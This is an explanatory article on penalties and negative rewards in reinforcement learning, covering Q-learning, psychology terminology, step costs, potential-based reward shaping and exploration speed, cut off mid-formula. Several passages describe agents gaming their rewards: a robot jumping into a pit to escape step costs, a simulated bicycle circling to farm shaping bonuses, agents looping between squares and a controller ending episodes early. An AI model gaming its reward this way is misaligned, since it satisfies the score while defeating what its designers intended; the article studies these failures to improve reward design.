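# Penalties and negative reward in training learning agents with a teacher

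## What is a penalty signal, and how does it differ from negative reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback on its behaviour. A penalty is a negative number in that feedback, intended to make the preceding behaviour less likely. Engineers use penalties to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. A penalty may come from the task itself or from a teacher, meaning any person, program or model that judges or corrects the agent during training. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the psychology of animal learning, but some terms have changed meaning. Machine-learning writers often call penalties "negative reinforcement", but psychologists use that term for making a behaviour more frequent and call the opposite effect "punishment".

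### A robot, a goal and a pit

Take a floor of six squares, with a small robot in the bottom left corner:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| start | pit | goal |

The robot gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into the pit, and 0 for every other move. After it reaches the goal or falls into the pit, it returns to the start and tries again.

The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state. An untrained robot might give each move a probability of one quarter in every state. The reward is the number that follows a move. In technical use, a reward can be negative, and a penalty is a negative reward.

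What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward one step later counts:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the safe route (up, right, right, down) gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Stepping right from the start gives −1 immediately. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. If the robot acts optimally after its first move, Q(start, up) = 0.729 and Q(start, right) = −1. A robot that knew the optimal action values could choose its best move in each square by taking the action with the highest value.

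At the outset it has no such values and must estimate them. Chris Watkins introduced a method for this, Q-learning, in 1989. After each move the agent revises one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the state the move led to, and the "max" term is the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the move's value and the old one. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

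Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot steps down from square B into the pit. The reward is −1. The attempt is over, so the term for the next state is 0, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5. A second fall lowers it to −0.75 and a third to −0.875, and further falls bring it closer to −1. After just one fall, "down" is the worst-rated move at B, so a robot that usually takes its best-rated move will repeat the mistake only when it explores by trying a random move.

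The penalty also lowers only the estimate for the move that incurred it. When the robot next goes from A to B, the update uses the best estimate at B, which is still 0, so the estimate for moving towards the pit's edge does not fall. Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so an exploratory step into the pit does lower the value of approaching it. In a standard test problem, each move gives a reward of −1, stepping off a cliff gives −100, and the agent moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, right along the edge, and its agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa produces a longer path away from the edge and a better score during training. How cautious a penalty makes the agent therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the size of the penalty.

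Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy's parameters directly. They make an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it, and less probable when that return was negative.

### Four kinds of consequence

Psychologists who study how consequences shape voluntary behaviour use "positive" and "negative" only to mean that something is added or removed after the behaviour. They call the consequence "reinforcement" if the behaviour then becomes more frequent and "punishment" if it becomes less frequent.

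| | Something pleasant | Something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Positive reinforcement: a rat presses a lever, receives food, and presses more often | Positive punishment: a child touches a hot stove, feels pain, and stops touching it |
| Removed | Negative punishment: parents take away a teenager's phone after a late night out, and late nights become rarer | Negative reinforcement: a child puts on headphones, the noise of the fireworks fades, and the child puts them on again next time |

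The −1 for falling into the pit is like the pain of touching a hot stove. Taking back a point the robot had already earned would be more like taking away a phone, but the learner can't distinguish the two because it receives only one number per step, and losing a point is also −1. Withholding a reward can weaken a behaviour without any negative reward. If reaching the goal were no longer rewarded, an estimate of 0.8 for the last move would drop to 0.4 at the next visit. Psychologists use the term extinction for the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

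Psychologists also define punishment by its effect, whereas engineers identify a penalty by its sign and purpose. If a scolding leads an attention-hungry pupil to misbehave more, psychologists count it as reinforcement. A penalty can therefore fail to punish, and one very common kind regularly reinforces behaviour instead.

A step cost is a small penalty for every action until the task ends. Change the robot's rewards so that each move costs 1, including the move that ends the attempt, and nothing else counts. Let all estimates start at a gloomy −4, with α and γ as before. From square C, moving down reaches the goal, and the estimate for that move becomes −4 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 + 4) = −2.5. Moving left to B instead gives −4 + 0.5 × (−1 − 3.6 + 4) = −4.3. Both moves drew the same penalty of −1, yet one estimate rose and the other fell. Reaching the goal cut short a run of costs that the old estimate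 had included, and the robot will now make that move more often. This is the closest thing in reinforcement learning to negative reinforcement in the psychologist's sense: a behaviour grows more frequent because something unpleasant stops. (With estimates that start at 0, every move loses value as the robot tries it, and the move into the goal ends up losing least.)

However, any end to the attempt brings this relief, including falling into the pit. In this version of the task, jumping straight into the pit has a return of −1, while the four moves to the goal have a return of −3.44, so the robot learns to jump. Designers mostly add step penalties to encourage short routes, and these penalties also affect how fast an agent learns, but they reinforce any exit that has no penalty of its own.

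The language-model papers use "negative reinforcement" differently. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a checking program that scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer received the same score. The researchers split the training objective into a part that raises the probability of right answers and a part that lowers the probability of wrong ones, and named the second part "negative sample reinforcement". They also trained models on that part alone, which is penalty-only training. In the scheme above, this is punishment, because the −1 follows an answer and makes that answer rarer.

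The word "reinforcement" entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, where it meant strengthening. Some psychologists later used it for weakening as well. In the 1960s, engineers began using "reinforcement learning" to mean trial-and-error learning in general. Readers who know the word from the name of the field will naturally take "negative reinforcement" to mean learning from negative numbers.

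One school of psychology treats punishment as a form of negative reinforcement, because whatever the animal does instead, even standing still, escapes the punishment and so is strengthened. Something similar happens in a language model. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the penalised token raises the probability of others, and Zhu and colleagues show that the gains go mostly to tokens the model already favoured. The similarity is weak, though, because there was no unpleasant condition beforehand for those other tokens to end.

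A designer who assigns only positive rewards and zeros may still penalise failures without realising it, because common algorithms for training language models shift the rewards so that each batch averages zero. If half the answers in a batch earn 1 and the other half earn 0, the wrong answers enter the update as −0.5.

### Where the number comes from

A learner cannot tell from a reward of −1 who or what produced it. Possible sources differ in what they can observe and in the kinds of errors they make.

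Some penalties come from the environment, such as the −1 a chess program receives for losing a game or a balancing robot receives for dropping its pole. Such a signal is hard to dispute, but it may arrive long after the action that caused it. Other penalties come from rules a designer writes in advance, such as a small deduction for jerky movement of a robot arm. These rules apply everywhere, including in situations the designer didn't anticipate, as with the robot that learned to jump into the pit.

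A human trainer who watches a robot and presses a button to penalize it can object to things that no sensor measures. But people react late, and a press that comes two seconds after a mistake penalizes some other action. Trainers may also intend the press to mean something other than "subtract one from the score".

An automatic verifier is a program or model that marks an answer as right or wrong. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a fixed function that checked whether the response was correct. This avoids paying for human labels and gives the agent little opportunity to earn reward by fooling a judge, but it only works for questions with checkable answers. For qualities such as tact or clarity, developers can have a second model do the grading. This teacher model can grade many more kinds of responses than an exact check can, but its mistakes become errors in the training signal.

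### Thorndike, Turing and the child machine

In 1911 Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who timed cats escaping from puzzle boxes, stated the law of effect: responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected to the situation, and responses followed by discomfort become less so. He later revised the law, in part because reward and punishment turned out not to have equal and opposite effects. B. F. Skinner dropped satisfaction from his account and worked from what an observer could count, and psychologists still define reinforcement and punishment by whether a behaviour becomes more or less frequent.

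Alan Turing applied the idea to machines in a 1948 report, where he sketched a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no settled action, it would pick one at random and record it provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.

In the essay that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence, Turing (1950) suggested building a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. The child machine would start as something like a notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". It would be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal were unlikely to recur, while a reward signal made the events that led up to it more likely. His description of punishment is very nearly the modern definition of a penalty, and Turing added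 that it does not assume the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

In the early 1960s Donald Michie built MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position, with a coloured bead for each possible move. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, then added beads for the moves played after a win or draw and removed them after a loss. If a box holds four beads of each of three colours, removing one bead for a losing move cuts that move's chance from 33% to 27% and raises each of the others to 36%. In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers described BOXES, a controller that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a signal sent when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track.

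Turing wrote that punishments and rewards "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of punishments and rewards. In modern terms, each two-way verdict carries at most one bit. Picking out one word from a list of a thousand takes about ten verdicts, so a text of 200 words would take about 2,000. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would end up "very sore indeed". Turing therefore proposed adding "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. Once punishments and rewards had taught the machine to obey these orders, it would need far fewer punishments and rewards.

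A right-or-wrong verdict still carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. Zhu and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems and sampled eight answers to each, so one pass through the set produced 60,000 verdicts, or at most 60,000 bits, as much as 7,500 characters of plain text take up. Their models could learn from so little information because they had already learned language and a good deal of mathematics from text, which Turing would have called an unemotional channel. This fits the paper's analysis, in which penalising wrong answers refined what the models already knew and did not introduce entirely new behaviour.

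## When does adding a penalty change what the agent finally does?

An added penalty can change the best policy only if the total penalty depends on what the agent does. When the robot on the six-square floor lost 1 point for every move, it learned to jump into the pit, although nobody had rewarded jumping. In other tasks, a designer can subtract 1, or 1,000, from every reward without changing the agent's choices, so the sign of the rewards does not explain the difference.

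### Adding the same number to every reward

Consider a heating controller that runs for ever and receives 1 for each comfortable minute and 0 for each uncomfortable one. Now add a constant b to every reward. Whatever the controller does, its return changes by

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and b = −5, the reward is −4 for a comfortable minute and −5 for an uncomfortable one. Every action value falls by 50, so the same action still has the highest value, and the controller behaves exactly as before even though no reward is positive any more.

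A reward's effect depends on how it compares with the alternatives. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) trained agents on a chain of 60 states with a goal at the far end. In one version, ordinary states gave −1 and regularly spaced subgoals gave −0.7. Although negative, the −0.7 encouraged agents to reach the subgoals because the surrounding states gave a lower reward.

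In a task that ends after T steps, the constant contributes less:

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The total reward added by a constant b at every step depends on the number of steps T, over which the agent often has some control. With γ = 0.9 and b = −1, the loss ranges from 1 for a single step to 10 for an endless attempt. A negative constant therefore favours policies that end early, and a positive constant favours policies that carry on. If an agent with γ = 0.99 gets 0.1 for every step and 1 for finishing, its best policy is never to finish, because collecting 0.1 forever is worth 10.

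The asymmetry arises because the agent receives no reward after the end, as if it stayed forever in a state where every step gives 0. A designer who adds a constant to the rewards changes only those before the end. So in a task that can end, the sign of a per-step reward matters, because if it is negative, carrying on is worse than having stopped.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behaviour scores best if all attempts last equally long, but it can if their lengths vary. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used only negative rewards for a landing task, where ending the attempt usually meant success. In two other tasks, which had a fixed length, the choice between positive and negative rewards was arbitrary.

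### When the pit is the better exit

Suppose that a goal worth +1 is five steps away, a pit worth −1 is one step away, and each step costs c. Without discounting, the two returns are:

| Cost per step | Going to the goal: 1 − 5c | Jumping into the pit: −1 − c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −1.6 |

The agent prefers the pit once the step penalty c exceeds 0.5, because the goal's reward is 2 higher than the pit's but takes four more steps to reach. Discounting hardly changes this threshold here, raising it to about 0.54 when γ = 0.9.

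Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made this effect familiar with a small grid world in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each. At the usual penalty of 0.04 per move, an agent in the bottom row takes the long way round to avoid the −1 exit. As the penalty grows, the agent takes shorter, riskier routes. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) labels the stages by how bad life is for the agent, from "unpleasant" to "painful".

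When the penalty is about 1.65 per move, the agent heads for the nearest exit from every square, even if that exit is the bad one. The rule from the table roughly explains why. From the square beside the bad exit, the good exit is only one move further away, so without slips the penalty would have to exceed 2 for the agent to prefer the bad exit. Slips make the longer route even longer, which lowers this threshold. From the bottom right corner, the good exit is three moves further away than the bad one, so without slips a penalty of two-thirds would be enough. If each move earns a small bonus instead, the agent avoids both exits forever.

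An agent may learn to end an episode early to avoid further penalties, even when a better policy exists. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined a simulated pendulum whose controller had to keep costs low. The simulation stopped when the pendulum strayed too far. This created a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves, in which the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds to escape further costs. Many benchmark tasks avoid this by giving the agent an "alive bonus" for every step, but in tasks that the agent ought to finish, it may delay finishing to collect more of the bonus.

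Designers can also change the value of the final state. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends raising it when step rewards are negative and lowering it when they are positive. This suits tasks whose endings are all successes or all failures. On a floor with both a goal and a pit, raising one shared value for all endings would also make the pit more attractive.

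### When no one chose the sign

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being told the expert's reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for moves with a higher D. Some researchers used the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others used log D, which is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this choice could determine what the agent learned.

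In one example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, with γ = 0.99, the first step earns about 0.30 and the last about 0.48, for a return of 0.77. Another agent goes to state 2, returns to state 1, and goes to state 2 again before finishing. It earns almost nothing for the step back but earns the 0.30 twice, so its return is 1.06, higher than the expert's.

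Kostrikov and colleagues also froze an untrained discriminator that gave every move a D of 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. With no demonstrations, a simulated one-legged robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the attempt ends when the robot falls and it learned to stay up to keep collecting the reward. A good score under the positive formula was therefore weak evidence of imitation. The negative formula encouraged agents to end the attempt, and it failed in tasks where survival mattered. Under a formula that allowed both signs, most rewards were negative early in training because the discriminator could easily tell a beginner from an expert, and agents often learned to end the attempt.

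One remedy is to have the discriminator also score the state after an episode ends, instead of automatically giving it zero. On a task that a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely without this correction, despite 600 demonstrations. With it, the method soon learned to imitate them.

Rewards learned from human preferences have a similar gap. A person's comparison of two equally long clips of behaviour shows which has the higher total reward, but adding the same constant to every step raises both totals equally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an attempt is desirable. Some earlier projects avoided the problem by giving every attempt the same length. The paper suggests explicitly adding the state after the end to the data, with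 a reward of 0.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers often reward an agent for partial progress, because a single reward at a distant goal gives an untrained agent little to learn from. Adding such rewards or penalties to the task's own reward is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it collected rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

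Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent moving along a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more than any fixed goal reward by repeating this indefinitely instead of reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before shaping. Human trainers who praise every good step but seldom object to bad ones can create the same kind of loop.

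In general, an agent that gets a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away gains reward on every loop that changes its distance from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated that an agent in their grid world could get a return of about 2 by moving back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. They then trained 20 agents with such a bonus, half on a maze with a wall and half on one with a strip of lava. None learned to reach the goal, and almost all of their test attempts contained loops. When they kept the same distance measure but added a matching penalty for moving away, 17 of 20 agents learned to reach the goal.

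### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out what the matching charge has to be. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets credit for the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path of three moves, the discounted extras add up to

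[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential added on each move cancels the potential subtracted on the next, so the sum telescopes. After T moves, the total is γᵀ times the last state's potential minus the starting state's potential. If the attempt ends in a state with potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took. In a task without end, the last state's term shrinks towards 0 if the potentials are bounded.

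This example uses the six-square floor again, with γ = 0.9. The potential is 1 at the start, 2 at A, 3 at B, 4 at C, and 0 at both the goal and the pit.

| Route | Extra rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Up, right, right, down into the goal | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −4 | −1 |
| Right into the pit | −1 | −1 |
| Up, back down, right into the pit | 0.8, −1.1, −1 | −1 |

The move into the goal carries a penalty of 4, the largest in the table, but a robot that learns the true values will still make it. With the task's own rewards included, the safe route returns 0.729 − 1 = −0.271 and the direct jump returns −2.

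The same result follows from the equation that optimal action values satisfy, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the same equation for the task with the extra reward F, so the new action values are Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, so the best action stays best. The values of any fixed policy shift in the same way, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

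Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other extra reward that depends only on the move and the states it connects will make a worse policy optimal in some task. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant c to every reward, as in the shifts above, amounts to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). For a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is 10. A move between ordinary states then brings 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which matches the step penalty. But shaping also requires endings to have potential 0, as Marek Grześ set out in 2017, so a move into an ending would have to bring −10.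 An ordinary step penalty takes away only 1 for that last move. If it took away 10, the robot would lose as much by leaving as by staying for ever, and would have no reason to jump into the pit.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns which policies are best and does not guarantee that an agent will find them quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for learners such as Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial value estimates. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience later corrects.

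Even when the potential is each state's true optimal value, an agent can be slow to settle on the best route. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, where every optimal move then earned exactly 0 and every other move earned less. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had still not settled on the best route after 100,000 steps. When estimates started at 1, every move turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all, often several times. When they started at −1, a poor move could look better than the untried ones, so the agent kept repeating it. A starting value of 0.01 worked well.

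Adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the endings can correct such a mismatch without changing the best policy. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley with a penalty of 1 per step, the best results came from a constant that cancelled the step penalty. But in the grid with step penalties, the calculated constant gave a large bonus for any ending, including running out of time. Some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to the square where an earlier attempt had timed out.

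An agent can also come to harm while it is still learning a policy that avoids that harm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set each state's potential to minus its distance from the goal, scaled so that the start had potential −1. Lava ends the attempt, so it must have potential 0. An agent halfway to the goal, at potential −0.5, therefore receives an extra reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the extra reward adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training has not yet learned how much other reward it loses by dying. With straight-line distance, 53% of attempts early in training ended in lava, against 23% without shaping.

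The distance measure used for shaping also mattered. In the lava maze, straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, did not clearly speed up learning. A potential based on the shortest safe path did, raising the success rate averaged over training from 56% without shaping to 84%. In the easier maze with a wall, however, 3 of 10 agents with that potential and a narrower field of view never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents did. The failed agents went round in loops. Shifting the potential did not fix this, and the cause is still unknown.

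The proof concerns the task and does not cover how a particular learning program behaves. Neural networks only approximate values, and many programs rescale rewards during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews what still holds under these conditions and concludes that the effect of changing rewards on such learners is still largely unsettled.

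Rewards often change because teachers revise their opinions. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials may change during training if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state matches the amount added when it arrived. Suppose a teacher rates square B at 3 when the robot arrives and raises the rating to 5 before it leaves. The amount subtracted must be 3. If it is 5, the net amount added depends on whether the robot passed through B, and the guarantee no longer holds. The same error can occur when a program stores old moves to learn from later and updates only one of the two potentials. Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on the learner's own changing estimates, the result does not carry over to the original task without further proof. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to let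 a model that interprets images supply potentials and improve them throughout training.

Language models can also write reward programs, but those programs often lack the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses in generated rewards can favour longer attempts. A one-time milestone bonus avoids that accumulation, but it can still make a route through the milestone look better than it is. To repair bonuses that reward exploration, Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the program subtract every bonus again by the end of the attempt. Their 2025 method instead corrects each bonus using the learner's own value estimates. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that demands long exploration, this method kept the benefit of the bonuses, which earlier corrections had lost.

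*PGPO* (2026) uses the potential difference to decide which steps of a long task deserve credit. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that share a state, then uses the differences in the policy update. Because this changes the update rather than the reward, the 1999 theorem does not by itself guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

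## Can penalties make learning faster?

Penalizing each move can greatly shorten the time a Q-learning agent takes to find its goal, even when the best route stays the same. If every estimate starts at 0 and only the goal brings a reward, the agent moves at random until it happens to reach the goal. With a penalty of 1 per move, the moves it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones.

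### A random walk to the first reward

If an agent earns a reward only at the goal, its value estimates stay at zero until it first gets there, so it keeps choosing at random among equally rated moves. In *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (1991), Whitehead calculated how long this first search takes in tasks where all states at the same distance from the goal offer the same mix of moves. If moves away from the goal outnumber moves towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. For example, when 55% of the moves that change the distance increase it, adding ten steps to the greatest distance makes the search about seven times as long. Whitehead expected moves away from the goal to be more common in many real tasks. A robot that fits engine parts together at random, for instance, will mostly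 make useless or harmful moves.

Two years later, *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that the same algorithm avoids exponential search if the designer penalizes each move or changes the initial estimates. The analysis covers deterministic tasks in which the agent can get from every state to every other. With a penalty of 1 per move, the agent reaches the goal in at most on the order of |A||S|² moves, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved tight bounds for Q-learning and a related algorithm, and showed how the bounds depend on the layout of the states.

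### Seven moves along a corridor

In one example, an agent starts on square 1 of a four-square corridor, and the goal is square 4. The agent can move left or right, except on square 1, where it can only move right. Both α and γ are 1, and the agent always takes its best-rated move. When two moves tie, it chooses left, away from the goal.

With a reward only at the goal, this agent goes from square 1 to square 2 and back forever, because both estimates at square 2 stay at 0. If it broke ties at random, it would need nine moves on average to reach the goal. With a step cost of 1 and no other reward, it gets there in seven, despite always choosing left in a tie:

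| Move | Squares | Estimates before the move (left, right) | New estimate for the move taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | none, 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0, 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | none, −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | −2, 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 0, 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 6 | 2 to 3 | −2, −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 7 | 3 to 4 | −2, 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The step penalty changes the agent's behaviour on the fourth move. The agent has already gone left from square 2, which lowered its estimate for that move to −2. Its estimate for the untried move right is still 0, so it goes right. In a corridor of 60 squares, this agent would reach the goal in 175 moves, while moving at random would take 3,481 on average.

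A little bookkeeping shows why the search must end soon. Write U(s) for the best estimate in state s. The agent always takes the move with that estimate, and the update replaces it with −1 + U(s′). Each move therefore changes the sum of all estimates by U(s′) − U(s) − 1. Over a series of moves the U terms cancel, much as the potentials do in reward shaping, and when the agent reaches the goal the sum has fallen by exactly 1 per move. In the corridor, the five estimates add up to −7 after seven moves. But no estimate can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of moves to the goal and so never lower than −|S|. There are at most |A||S| estimates, so the agent must reach the goal within |A||S|² moves. (This simple version assumes that every move takes the agent to a different state.)

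Random movement took quadratic time in the plain corridor because a wrong move there sets the agent back one step. Suppose that 20 squares lie between the start and the goal, and that each has one move forward and one trapdoor back to the start. An agent choosing at random needs 3,145,726 moves on average to reach the goal. With a step cost, the same calculation gives a limit of 671 moves.

According to Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, no algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a worst case that grows more slowly, over all such tasks, than that of Q-learning with penalties. In particular tasks, though, a map can make learning much faster, because a Q-learner without one spends much of its time retracing known ground. In one layout with 61 states, Q-learning can need 13,485 moves, while a version that remembers where each move led and takes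 the shortest known path to the next untried one needs at most 1,484. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, found a similar difference in practice. On one grid with obstacles, a program that explored the whole grid and then calculated the best routes used about a twenty-third as many actions as their fastest Q-learner.

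### Optimistic initial values

Under a step cost, an initial estimate of 0 is too high because every true value is negative. Such overestimates, called optimistic initial values, can produce the same search without any penalty. For example, the four-square corridor could have a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with every estimate starting at 1 and γ set to 0.9. The first move right lowers its own estimate to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first move left from square 2 lowers its estimate to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The untried move right from square 2 still has an estimate of 1, so the agent takes it, and it goes on to make the same seven moves as before.

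A step cost encourages exploration only if the initial estimates are high enough. With a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, a first move that leads to another unexplored state changes its estimate from the initial value c to −1 + 0.9c. This lowers the estimate only if c is above −10, the value of incurring the step cost forever. An agent whose estimates start at −20 would raise the estimate for its first move to −19 and then prefer that move to any untried one.

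### The action gap

The value of the best action in a state minus the value of the second best is the action gap. A larger gap helps a learner because small errors in its estimates are less likely to put the wrong action on top. Sowerby and colleagues calculated the gap for three reward schemes on their 60-state chain, with γ = 0.95:

| Reward scheme | Action gap |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
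| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

These numbers match the gap at the far end of the chain, 59 moves from the goal, where the goal's reward is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. A wasted move delays that reward by one step, which reduces its value by 5%, or about 0.0024. With a step penalty, a wasted move adds one more penalty of 1 at the end of the journey, which discounting reduces to about 0.0485. Combining the two schemes adds the two gaps. In the experiment, Q-learning learned faster with the step penalty or the combination than with the goal reward alone.

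The action gap can't be the whole explanation. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would produce the same gap as the step cost, but an agent whose value estimates start at 0 would still wander at random until its first success. The step cost also makes those initial estimates optimistic, which no positive goal reward can do. The gap matters more once the agent has found the goal and must learn the best move in every state.

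Sowerby and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for rewards with a large action gap that need little lookahead. They measured lookahead by the smallest discount factor at which the rewards still favour the intended policy. For Russell and Norvig's small grid, the program's search produced a step cost of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a penalty of 1 for the bad exit. The standard values are 0.04, 1 and 1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's best-rated action was the intended one 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the standard ones. The step cost is nearly the same fraction of the goal reward in both sets, but the penalty for the bad exit is much larger relative to both in the new set. The gain of about 6% is modest compared with the gain a step cost can give an agent that otherwise gets no feedback before the goal.

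More detailed feedback didn't always help. On the chain, the agent learned more slowly with the fixed subgoal reward of −0.7 than with just the step cost and goal reward. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal worked better. The researchers also tried giving every state its own reward. One such scheme, with an action gap near 0, performed much worse than the one their program designed.

### A teacher who judges each move

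A per-step penalty is the same for good and bad moves, so the agent still has to discover which way the goal lies. A teacher who knows the way can tell it. In Whitehead's analysis, an external critic watches the learner and on some steps gives +R for the best action or −R for any other. The learner keeps a running average of this feedback for each action in each state, separate from its action values, and chooses the action with the highest sum of the two.

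With such a critic, the expected search time is at most

(k/p) × |S| × b

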